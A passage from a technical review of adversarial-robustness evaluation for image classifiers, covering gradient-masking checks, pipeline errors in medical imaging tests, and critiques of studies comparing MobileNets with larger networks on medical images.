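| Sensitivity | 90% (79–96%) before, 10% (4–21%) under attack |
| Specificity | 90% (88–92%), healthy images not attacked |
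| Accuracy | 90% (88–92%) before, 86% (84–88%) under attack |
| Attack success | 40 of 45 detected cases, 89% (77–95%) |
| Effect of ε | Sensitivity and specificity at each ε, median minimum perturbation and its denominator |
| Threshold | Its value and the data used to set it |
| Referral | Share referred, and share wrong but not referred, with and without attack |
| Cost of errors | Agreed weights and total cost before and under attack |
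| Training runs | Number of copies, mean and standard deviation |
| Visibility | Readers, images, question asked and false alarms, with PSNR and SSIM as extra detail |
| Ordinary faults | Same measures on separate rows for noise, blur and compression |

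## Checking that the evaluation itself is sound

A tester has to check the attack as well as the model, because a robust accuracy of 60% can mean either that the model resists attack on 60% of the images or that the attack was too weak to find the changes that would have fooled it. Errors in preparing the images can also lower the score, so that an attack appears to succeed when it did nothing.

### How a gradient becomes useless

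Gradient masking is a condition in which gradients are useless to an attack although the model is still easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step in the network has no usable slope or because of numerical errors. The rounding in an INT8 network is an example.
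- Stochastic gradients come from a model that adds randomness to each prediction, so a single gradient is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control on their way back through a very long computation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides the gradients that many attacks need without making the model robust. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of them. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training.

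The straight-through gradient described earlier for INT8 networks is a simple case of their remedy for shattered gradients. To handle randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Masking can also appear in a network trained without any defence. Mahmood and colleagues found this in their ballot classifiers and knew of no earlier case. In their smallest convolutional network, the first gradient was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 blank ones. A medical classifier with the same fault could seem to resist every attempt to hide disease, even though attacks on healthy images easily caused false alarms. The tester should therefore count zero gradients separately for diseased and healthy images.

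### Signs of masking

Athalye's group lists five signs of gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turns them into routine checks. Each sign is a result that a well-run attack should not produce. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, an attacker who has the model's weights can also use any method that doesn't need them, and a larger perturbation limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The last row of the table adds a related warning sign, a loss that never changes.

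| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM fools more images than PGD | PGD is stuck, or its step size is wrong | Plot the loss at every step for a few images, then try smaller steps |
| A black-box attack fools images on which white-box attacks fail | Missing or misleading gradients | List those images, inspect their gradients and try another loss |
| PGD with ε = 255 grey levels leaves accuracy above 0% | Zero gradients, or an error in projection or clipping | Count the zero gradients and measure how far the pixels moved |
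| Random noise finds changes that PGD missed | A jagged loss around the image | Average the gradient over many slightly shifted copies |
| A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate | A stuck attack, or images that were wrong from the start | Increase the step size with ε, then run the attack at ε = 0 |
| The loss stays the same from the first step | Saturated probabilities or rounding | Use the margin loss, or a straight-through gradient |

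The first two signs apply only to attacks on the model's own gradients. The retinal tests showed that FGSM can beat PGD on images transferred from another network even when both attacks work correctly. A success rate that stays flat as ε grows also doesn't indicate a fault in the evaluation if it is already at 100%.

Carlini and his co-authors point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by half the full range can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier should then do better than guessing. This check can mislead in a screening test, where most images are healthy, because a network that labels the grey image healthy is still right most of the time. If the attacker can change every pixel by the full range (ε = 255), they can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should reach 0% on both diseased and healthy images.

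Random search takes far more computation than the noise control in the minimum set of attacks. Athalye's group suggests trying 100,000 or more random points per image. For 100 images, that is 10 million predictions, which would take about 45 days at the 390 milliseconds per image that Mukta and colleagues measured for MobileNetV2 on a cloud CPU. A tester without a graphics processor will have to use fewer images.

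Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. They tested it on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 2 grey levels. Under 10-step PGD, accuracy was 65.44% without the noise and 70.26% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the network without noise, which showed that the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

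Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of blaming masking for any odd result. In the malaria study, rounding could not have masked the gradients because, according to the published procedure, they were computed on a network without rounding. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient and warn against following it mechanically.

### Testing the gradient and the attack directly

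A tester can check a gradient by comparing it with a measured slope. *DRIFT* (2025) does this by moving the image a small distance η both ways along a random direction v:

measured slope = (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

To predict the slope along a direction v, each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the matching entry of v and the products are added. The paper uses ten directions per image and reports that most mismatches are between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with a median gradient size of 1.67. A close match shows that the gradient is right near the image, but PGD could still get stuck a few grey levels away. The comparison is also unsuitable for a simulated INT8 network, because the straight-through gradient is designed to differ from the true slope.

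Another simple test is to replace the gradient with random noise and rerun the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this test for a defence that compresses images before classification. The attack did about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient carried little useful information.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, built software that watches an attack for six problems:

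| Problem | What triggers the warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the step that causes the problem |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image doesn't | Keep the best image from the whole run |
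| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image fools a stand-in but not the real model | Include every part of the real model in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

They run the first two checks on ten images before the main attack, since a full run is pointless if the gradients are unusable.

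Pintor's group examined the four most widely used attack libraries, including Torchattacks, and found that their PGD code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so it lost some successful attacks. AutoAttack returned the original image whenever it failed, so a tester who saves its failures to try them on a phone may be using unaltered photographs. It is better to save the highest-loss image from each run.

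Correcting the evaluation sometimes lowered the measured robust accuracy dramatically. One defence that combined several networks had 48% robust accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100 steps. Another, which trained the network to make extremely confident predictions, fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used raw scores instead of probabilities. APGD with cross-entropy had left that model at 99%, while APGD with DLR reduced it to 0%. The software gave no warnings for two networks whose evaluations were sound, one undefended and one with standard adversarial training.

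The check did, however, flag all six recent defended models in a further test, because unlimited attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried. This check alone doesn't justify Pintor and colleagues' conclusion that those evaluations are unreliable, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still have searched well within 8 grey levels of it. The flag is still a reason to repeat the attack with a different loss.

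It is also possible to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Generate random altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and at least one at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its final layer. Train a new two-class layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other.
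3. Run the attack on this modified network. At least one successful change now exists within the budget, so a good attack should find one.

To pass the test, an attack must find the planted example for at least 95% of images, and a random search with the same number of tries should do much worse. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted example was too easy to find. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. On MobileNetV2 the new layer has only 1,280 inputs, so training one for each of 100 images takes little computation.

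The method can't catch every error. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked, even though the researchers had given the attack the model's predictions instead of the true labels. When a prediction was already wrong, the attack pushed the image away from that wrong answer and sometimes corrected it. In a medical test, the attack should always receive the reference diagnosis.

No single check catches every fault, so testers have to combine several. As of April 2026, *Auto-ART* (2026) found no unified procedure for checking for gradient masking that covers deterministic models, randomized models, multimodal models and AI agents.

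### Errors in the medical pipeline

Many false results come from the code around the attack. The best first check is to run the complete pipeline, including scaling, clipping, saving and scoring, with ε = 0. The attack can't change anything at that budget, so every diagnosis should match the one for the unaltered image. If accuracy drops, the pipeline is damaging the images.

Wrong input scaling is a common problem because networks from the same library can require different input ranges. In Keras, MobileNetV2 takes values from −1 to 1, but EfficientNetB0 takes values from 0 to 255 and rescales them itself. An image scaled for MobileNetV2 is therefore almost completely black on EfficientNetB0's scale. Clipping values to 0–1 causes similar damage if normalization has already made the darker pixels negative.

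Applying ε after normalization has a subtler effect, because the image still looks right but the attack has a different budget from the one in the report. This is what ε = 8/255 becomes if the code adds it to the network's input instead of to the original image:

| Values the network expects | Actual budget in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 (Keras MobileNetV2) | 4 |
| ImageNet mean and standard deviation (usual in PyTorch) | About 1.8 |
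| 0 to 255 (Keras EfficientNetB0) | 0.03 |

The ε = 0 run can't detect this error. The tester has to convert a finished image back to grey levels and measure its largest difference from the original.

Leaving batch normalization in training mode during evaluation can make a vulnerable model look robust. Zimmermann's group found this error in a published defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. After the group froze the batch normalization layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all of them, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. They don't separate the effects of the two changes.

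Saving an image as an 8-bit file can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. Many programs drop the fraction from each pixel value instead of rounding, so an increase of 1.3 levels becomes 1 but a decrease of 1.3 becomes 2. This darkens the image and may push the perturbation over its budget. The tester should round explicitly, reload each file, check the size of the change and classify the reloaded image.

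Two further errors can make the result misleading even when the attack works perfectly. One is patient overlap between the training and test sets, discussed earlier. This can happen even with one scan per patient, if the developer makes rotated or flipped copies before splitting the data. Comparing patient identifiers reveals the overlap if every copy keeps the patient's identifier.

The other error is to attack a classifier that never learned the task. Its accuracy on unaltered images will be close to guessing, or to the share of the largest class, so many of its answers may be wrong before the attack. Sensitivity and specificity on unaltered images reveal this problem, and without them a study can't show that its attack caused the errors.

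### Preprocessing defences on MobileNetV2

Mukta's group tested six preprocessing defences, such as blurring and JPEG compression, which are meant to remove a perturbation before the network classifies the image. They conclude that these defences partly work on ResNet50 but fail on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 because of the depthwise separable design. At ε = 0.001, the best defence for each network restored the correct answer for 52.2% of fooled images on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. The images showed everyday objects from Tiny ImageNet, and the only attack was FGSM.

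Their PSNR figures make it possible to check the budget. By the formula given earlier, each figure converts to an RMS change in grey levels:

| Stated ε | ResNet50 | Implied grey levels | MobileNetV2 | Implied grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.16 dB | 0.7 | 51.16 dB | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 40.04 dB | 2.5 | 44.18 dB | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 26.28 dB | 12.4 | 31.91 dB | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.19 dB | 24.9 | 26.28 dB | 12.4 |

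The twofold gap noted earlier at ε = 0.1 also appears at ε = 0.05. It is consistent with images scaled from 0 to 1 for ResNet50 and from −1 to 1 for MobileNetV2, although the paper gives −1 to 1 for all images. The same stated ε therefore doesn't test the two networks equally. This error can't explain why the defences worked better on ResNet50, because the larger perturbation to its images should have made recovery harder.

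The figures for ε = 0.001 suggest another error. That budget is only 0.26 of a grey level on one scale and 0.13 on the other, but both PSNR values imply a root-mean-square change of 0.7. Truncating pixel values to whole grey levels would produce this result, because it would erase every increase and turn every decrease into a full grey level. Changing half the values by one level gives a root-mean-square change of 0.71. If Mukta's group measured attack success before truncation, the perturbation could not be stored in an 8-bit image. If they measured it afterwards, the real budget was one grey level.

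The transfer results are harder to believe. Adversarial images made on either MobileNetV2 or ResNet50 fooled the other network 100% of the time at every ε. At ε = 0.001, attacks using each network's own gradients succeeded on only 90.8% of images for MobileNetV2 and 94.2% for ResNet50. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the signs of gradient masking, but wrong scaling is a more likely cause. Keras's ResNet50 expects values on roughly the 0–255 scale with ImageNet's average colours subtracted. If the code passed images from one network to the other without converting them, the second network would have misclassified nearly everything, including unaltered images.

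Transferring the unaltered images in the same way would test this explanation. Until someone does this, the 100% figure is not good evidence that perturbations transfer, and it can't support the paper's claim to have ruled out gradients as the reason the defences fail.

The EfficientNetB0 results probably come from a scaling error too. Its PSNR is 4.56 decibels at every ε, which implies a change of about 151 grey levels. Mukta's group attributes this to the network's internal scaling and leaves EfficientNetB0 out of the image-quality comparison, but keeps its attack and defence results. However, PSNR compares images outside the network, which internal scaling can't change. More likely, the attack code clipped an image on the 0–255 scale to the range −1 to 1, which would leave it almost blank, and a photograph differs from a blank frame by roughly 151 grey levels.

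A blank image would also explain why the attack succeeded on 99.4–100% of images at every ε and why almost no defence helped. After the strongest blur, EfficientNetB0 still classified 63.2% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.4% of the attacked ones. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it can't increase the largest pixel difference between two images. If the attacked images had been within one grey level of the originals, this gap would be very surprising. This is an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require the code.

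Mukta's group also proposes using preprocessing to detect attacks, by flagging any image whose output changes a lot after preprocessing. But they report that preprocessing changes the network's answers for unaltered images and leaves those for attacked images mostly the same. On that evidence, the rule would flag unaltered images and miss most attacked ones. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the recovery rate counts only returns to the correct class and misses changes from one wrong class to another.

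The MobileNetV2 result is the best supported. Above the smallest ε, the PSNR values fit the stated scale, and the defences restored fewer than 9% of fooled images. At the smallest ε they restored 26.0%, which is consistent with 118 of the 454 fooled images. The defences did poorly against a one-step attack that took no account of them. The broader claim about depthwise separable networks is much weaker, because without EfficientNetB0 it depends on a single comparison between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50.

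### Success rates without a trained classifier

Curl and colleagues tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget, using skin, tissue, retinal and chest X-ray images. They found a near-zero correlation between attack success and image quality, and between attack success and ℓ2 distance. They conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure of risk.

The main problem is that all seven networks used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning, so they were never trained to diagnose anything. The paper doesn't explain how their outputs correspond to the 5 to 14 medical labels in each dataset. It also doesn't report the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. Curl's group defines the attack's success rate as the share of images that a network misclassifies after the attack, which includes any it misclassified before.

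The meaning of the success rates depends on what the code compared. If it compared ImageNet classes with medical labels, nearly every image would count as a success even without an attack. If it added an untrained output layer for the seven skin diagnoses, about 86% of predictions would be wrong by chance. If it counted changes in the network's own prediction, the attacks may have worked, but they would only have changed the label for a skin lesion from one everyday object to another.

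The results suggest that many images counted as successes regardless of what the attack did. As ε rose from 2 to 32 grey levels, the black-box success rate for convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Six attacks, from FGSM to much more elaborate ones, all had average black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The code is public, so someone could settle the question by measuring the success rate at ε = 0, where the images are unchanged.

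The seventh attack, which combines the gradients of several networks, reached 92.3%. Curl's group presents this as evidence that combining gradients makes attacks transfer better. But by their description, the attack used every network in the family it was tested on. It therefore seems to have had the target's own gradients, which would make it a white-box attack.

The correlations also need to be interpreted differently. Success rates barely changed over a 16-fold range of ε, so they could hardly correlate with image quality. For white-box attacks on convolutional networks, the average stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. For images of one size, PSNR is calculated from ℓ2 distance, so the perfect inverse ranking of the two is not a finding about medical images. The 3,500 combinations also contain at most 980 separate measurements of image quality, because each set of altered images was used against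 several target networks.

The advice to report image quality as well as success rate is still sound, because the two measure different things. But the near-zero correlation should not be used to argue that perturbation size hardly affects a medical classifier. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird networks, which had learned their task, accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation budget grew.

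## Whether compact networks and medical images are more vulnerable than others

Researchers have claimed that compact networks are easier to fool than large ones, and that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. If both claims were true, a tester could expect a compact network in a diagnostic phone app to be especially vulnerable even before attacking it. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The second is probably true of many radiology tasks, most likely because images with different diagnoses can look very similar, which also happens with other kinds of images.

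### Arguments from size

Compact networks may be more vulnerable because they have fewer channels and so less room to represent classes separately (the superposition argument described earlier). Separable filters may add to this vulnerability. A standard filter combines evidence from every input channel, so undisturbed channels can outweigh a disturbed one, but a depthwise filter takes input from only one channel. Mukta and colleagues blame this design for the failure of preprocessing defences on MobileNetV2.

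A small network might instead be less vulnerable than a large one. It can't represent functions as complicated, so its scores may change more gradually from one image to the next. It also has less capacity to memorize quirks of its training images.

Both arguments are really about how steeply the scores change, and the number of weights doesn't determine that. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image, the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools it is about

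ε ≈ lead of the correct diagnosis / sum of the absolute gradient entries of that lead

For example, if the correct diagnosis leads by 6 and the gradient entries add up to 4 per grey level, a change of about 1.5 grey levels is enough to change the prediction. MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 both have 150,528 inputs at the usual image size, and either could have the steeper gradient.

Even a compact network also has many parameters relative to the size of most medical datasets. A three-class MobileNetV2 fine-tuned on 1,000 images has more than 2,000 weights per image, which gives it ample capacity to overfit.

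### MobileNet against Inception and DenseNet

The usually cited comparisons date from 2018 to 2022. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned the original MobileNet and two much larger Inception networks on 1,300 skin lesion images in ten classes. They used half the images for training and kept each patient's images together. They attacked each network with images made on separately trained networks, using FGSM and two attacks that make more localized changes. They also tested Gaussian noise that altered the images by a similar amount, as measured by SSIM.

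| Accuracy | Inception V3 | Inception V4 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 71.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.3% | 76.1% | 64.7% |
| Transferred attacks, average | 64.1% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Points lost to the attacks | 6.9 | 17.7 | 23.6 |
| Points lost beyond the loss to noise | 5.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

MobileNet lost the most accuracy under attack, but plain noise caused a loss about two thirds as large. When each network's loss under noise is subtracted, Inception V4 has the largest remaining loss. Paschali and colleagues suggest that depth makes classifiers more resistant, although Inception V4 is deeper than Inception V3 and lost far more accuracy. The gap between MobileNet and Inception V4 came mostly from transferred FGSM, under which MobileNet averaged 27% accuracy and Inception V4 averaged 43%. Under DeepFool, they averaged 71% and 74%.

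Two studies from one Greek research group found that MobileNetV2 was the most vulnerable of several networks. In *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, Apostolidis and Papakostas embedded hidden messages, or watermarks, in scans, as hospitals do to protect patient details. They tried 81 positions for the watermark and reported the most harmful one for each network. With a 1,000-bit message at moderate strength, accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 96.8% to 88.1% for MobileNetV2, from 95.9% to 91.5% for DenseNet169, and from 96.2% to 94.4% for DenseNet201.

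Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest that MobileNetV2 may be weaker because it has fewer parameters, but they didn't test this. The models' ranking was also less consistent than their summary implies. At the highest watermark strength, DenseNet169 was less accurate than MobileNetV2 for six of the ten message lengths.

The second study removes fine detail from the image. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, described each image as a sum of mathematical patterns called moments, ranging from coarse to fine, and rebuilt it without the finest ones. A lower order means that fewer patterns remain. They also ran PGD on a model trained on unrelated data and transferred the perturbations. These are some of their accuracies on 365 chest X-rays:

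| Network | Unaltered | Order 80 | Order 40 | Transferred PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 97.8% | 56.2% | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| DenseNet169 | 97.3% | 69.3% | 33.2% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 99.2% | 82.7% | 54.0% | 91.7% |
| Inception V3 | 94.0% | 81.1% | 40.6% | 76.1% |
| Inception-ResNet | 97.3% | 86.6% | 60.0% | 77.8% |

MobileNetV2 was clearly the weakest under the milder treatment, but DenseNet169 and Inception V3 fell below it when more detail was removed. The group's other test used only 60 tissue images, so each image changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. MobileNetV2 began that test with the highest accuracy, 85.0%, and was still the most accurate after the mildest removal of detail, although it had the second-largest drop, after DenseNet201.

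Neither watermarking nor removing detail uses a gradient, so both are closer to ordinary image faults than to white-box attacks. The PGD images did use gradients, but from a network trained on different data, and with a budget of about 13 grey levels if ε is on a 0–1 scale. Without a noise control, nobody can tell how much of the damage from the PGD images was specific to the attack.

Together, the three studies suggest that MobileNets lose more accuracy than larger convolutional networks to moderate disturbances in general. Even that may not hold for newer versions, because MobileNetV3 was the most robust to noise in the malaria comparison mentioned earlier.

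### The shallow network that resisted attack

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion, that smaller networks are more robust. They trained a five-layer convolutional network and four ResNets from random starting weights, ten times each, on three medical tasks. All five networks were about 95–97% accurate on unaltered images. Under 20-step PGD, their average accuracies were:

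| Task and ε | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal OCT, 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

The values of ε are apparently in grey levels, because the paper gives its training budgets in 255ths. For each task, Rodriguez and colleagues chose the ε with the widest gap between networks, which exaggerates the differences. The skin result also depends on changes of a tenth of a grey level, which an 8-bit image can't store. The four ResNets' average accuracies on unaltered images are identical for OCT and skin, which is probably a copying error in the OCT results.

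The five-layer network's advantage is large on all three tasks. The ResNets show little sign of a trend beyond ResNet-8. Even ResNet-8's lead over ResNet-50 on skin images is less than two standard errors, if the ten runs are independent.

The most robust network is also not small. Its layers use 7×7 filters and double in width from 32 to 512 channels, which works out to about 8.5 million weights. That is about four times as many as a three-class MobileNetV2 and probably more than ResNet-8. The network is simple in that it is shallow, whereas MobileNetV2 has about 50 convolutional layers, roughly as many as ResNet-50. If shallowness made the network robust, this result gives no reason to expect the same of MobileNetV2.

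Rodriguez and colleagues ran only FGSM and PGD, so PGD may also have got stuck on the five-layer network. A query attack or a different loss would test whether it did.

Readers sometimes quote a different set of figures from this paper, in which PGD cut ResNet-8 from 94.0% to 82.1% on chest X-rays and ResNet-50 from 89.9% to 61.1%. Those networks had adversarial training, which means that they learned from adversarial images generated during training. The figures therefore don't describe ordinary networks. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after PGD:

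| Task and ε | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 10 | 94.0 → 82.1% | 88.3 → 74.1% | 84.9 → 73.0% | 89.9 → 61.1% |
| Skin, 1 | 88.1 → 82.4% | 89.6 → 74.5% | 88.0 → 80.0% | 89.6 → 74.9% |
| Retinal OCT, 4 | 78.1 → 47.3% | 71.0 → 62.6% | 62.8 → 57.1% | 88.7 → 68.0% |

On OCT, ResNet-8 lost 31 points and ResNet-50 lost 21, the reverse of their order on chest X-rays. But clean accuracy on OCT ranged from 63% to 89%, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of network size. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust after adversarial training.

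Depth may have the opposite effect on everyday images. Bortsova and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Su and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers. Deeper networks were slightly more robust than shallower ones of the same family, and architecture had more effect than size on how well attacks transferred between networks.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies that include a compact network haven't settled the question, and two of them contain signs of faulty evaluation.

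John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on four non-medical image datasets. They varied ε from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported each network's lowest accuracy. Under PGD, MobileNetV2 did worst on CIFAR-10, with 14.4% compared with 17.6% for DenseNet121 and 23.2% for ResNet50. But it did best on handwritten digits, with 69.6% compared with 21.2% for DenseNet121 and 31.9% for ResNet50.

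The attack probably failed on the digits, so these results do not show that the order depends on the data. If ε is on a 0–1 scale, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, as in the check described earlier, so accuracy on the ten digits should fall to about 10%. The CIFAR-10 results may have a different problem. Random noise cut ResNet50's accuracy from 92.4% to 51.2% or lower at every strength tested, even though the weakest was only a quarter of a grey level. Noise that faint should have almost no effect, so the code was probably damaging the images in some other way. On two datasets, DenseNet121's reported ranges are also the same under noise as under FGSM.

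*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compares MobileNetV3 with ResNet50, DenseNet121 and several transformers on tuberculosis screening. On the more balanced of its two datasets, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.5% under FGSM, 21.0% under PGD and 53.5% under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. MobileNetV3's accuracy fell to 45–47% under all three attacks. MobileNetV3 was therefore far more robust than ResNet50 under FGSM but less robust under the basic iterative method.

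Neither interpretation is reliable. FGSM harmed ResNet50's performance far more than the iterative attacks did, which is one of the warning signs listed earlier. MobileNetV3's accuracies are also identical to three decimal places under white-box attacks at ε = 0.02 and transferred attacks at ε = 0.05, which is hard to explain if the perturbations were different. AUC stayed close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for every network, whereas a strong white-box attack would normally push it well below that.

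Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four compact networks only with one another, so their study can't show whether size affects vulnerability. The networks' ranking changed with the attack and the dataset. The attention-based network ABMIL had the worst average rank under FGSM and the best under PGD. Under FGSM, three networks each came first on at least one dataset.

In the malaria study, MobileNetV3 and the much larger Swin-Tiny both collapsed under PGD.

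### Why strong attacks produce ties

A strong white-box attack often can't rank undefended networks because it reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to zero. Suppose network A misclassifies half the images after changes of 0.3 grey levels or less, and network B misclassifies half after changes of 0.6 or less. Network B is twice as robust by this measure, but both may have 0% accuracy at 2 grey levels. Weaker attacks leave a gap in accuracy between the networks, but the gap may reflect how well each attack was tuned. If the adversarial images were made on a surrogate network and transferred, the gap may reflect how closely each network resembles the surrogate.

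The median minimum perturbation avoids the tie. To compare architectures, the tester can search in steps of a tenth of a grey level and leave the images unrounded. A difference between medians of 0.3 and 0.6 grey levels could help explain what makes networks vulnerable, but it would hardly matter for a real device, where the smallest usable perturbation is one grey level.

Most comparisons also change several things at once, as in the earlier example of MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. Using the same learning rate for both networks doesn't make the comparison fair either, because that rate may suit only one of them.

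Training choices can greatly affect how vulnerable a single architecture is. Deem and colleagues found that shrinking brain scans from 512×512 to 160×160 pixels made their networks easier to fool, and that also leaving rotated and flipped copies out of the training data made them easier still to fool. Accuracy on unaltered scans could remain high despite these changes. Developers often give compact networks smaller images to save computation, so researchers comparing networks could easily mistake the effect of image size for an effect of network size.

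### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would change one property at a time:

| Compare | To measure the effect of | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 at five widths, from 0.35 to 1.4 times the usual number of channels | Size | Depth, filter type, starting method |
| Separable layers with 64 channels and standard layers with 23 | Filter type | Depth and, approximately, the number of weights |
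| Networks with half and all of the blocks, with widths adjusted | Depth | Filter type and number of weights |
| ImageNet weights and random starting weights | Pretraining | Architecture and medical training images |

The channel numbers in the second row give the two kinds of layer nearly equal numbers of weights. A separable 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 64 × 9 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 weights, and a standard 3×3 layer with 23 of each has 23 × 23 × 9 = 4,761. Adding a standard network with 64 channels would allow a comparison at equal width.

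Keras supplies ImageNet weights for several widths of MobileNetV2, so the first comparison needs only fine-tuning. For the filter and depth comparisons, the researchers would have to train from random weights or pretrain every version themselves.

Each network should get the same number of attempts at tuning its learning rate and weight decay, using only clean validation images. The researchers would then train five copies of each network on at least three medical datasets, split by patient, and attack them with several losses and a query-based method at a fixed image size. The main comparison would use test images that every network classifies correctly. These are probably the easier images, so the researchers would also report results for all test images.

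If network size affects vulnerability, the median minimum perturbation should rise or fall steadily with width on most of the datasets. If separable filters affect it, networks with and without them should still differ in median minimum perturbation when they have equal numbers of weights. The first comparison requires 75 fine-tuning runs (five copies at each of five widths, on three datasets), which is manageable for networks this small.

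Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that compact networks are inherently easier to fool remains unproven. There is weak to moderate evidence that the older MobileNets lose more accuracy under noise-like and transferred perturbations. For white-box attacks, there is no reliable evidence that being compact helps or hurts. A developer shouldn't present a small network as a defence, or switch to a larger one for protection.

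### The claim that medical images are easier to attack

The best-known evidence on the second question comes from Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 for three two-class tasks and attacked it with ε = 1/255:

| Accuracy | Diabetic retinopathy | Chest X-ray | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
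| No attack | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues scaled the images from −1 to 1, so the budget may have been only half a grey level. They say that everyday images, by contrast, often need a change of more than 8/255.

The comparison with everyday images is unfair because the figure for those images comes from another paper's targeted attacks, whereas the study's own attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet network can succeed with a much smaller change. In Mukta and colleagues' test on everyday objects, a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most one grey level fooled MobileNetV2 on 90.8% of images.

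Ma and colleagues' other results also suggest that an untargeted comparison could have come out differently. They trained chest X-ray networks with two, three and four classes, and under an FGSM attack at 0.3/255 the networks' accuracy was 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. If more classes make untargeted attacks easier, a 1,000-class ImageNet network should be especially easy to attack. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy under attack.

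They offer two explanations for the vulnerability they found. The first is that medical images can have complex textures. They mapped the parts of each image where a small change most affects the loss, and these areas were larger in some medical images than in everyday ones. They acknowledge that everyday images can have complex textures too, and call texture only a partial explanation.

Their main explanation is that ResNet-50 is too large for simple medical tasks. Its intermediate layers responded to medical images with much simpler patterns than to everyday images. They also moved images along two attack directions, by up to 8/255 in each, and plotted the loss. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the everyday ones.

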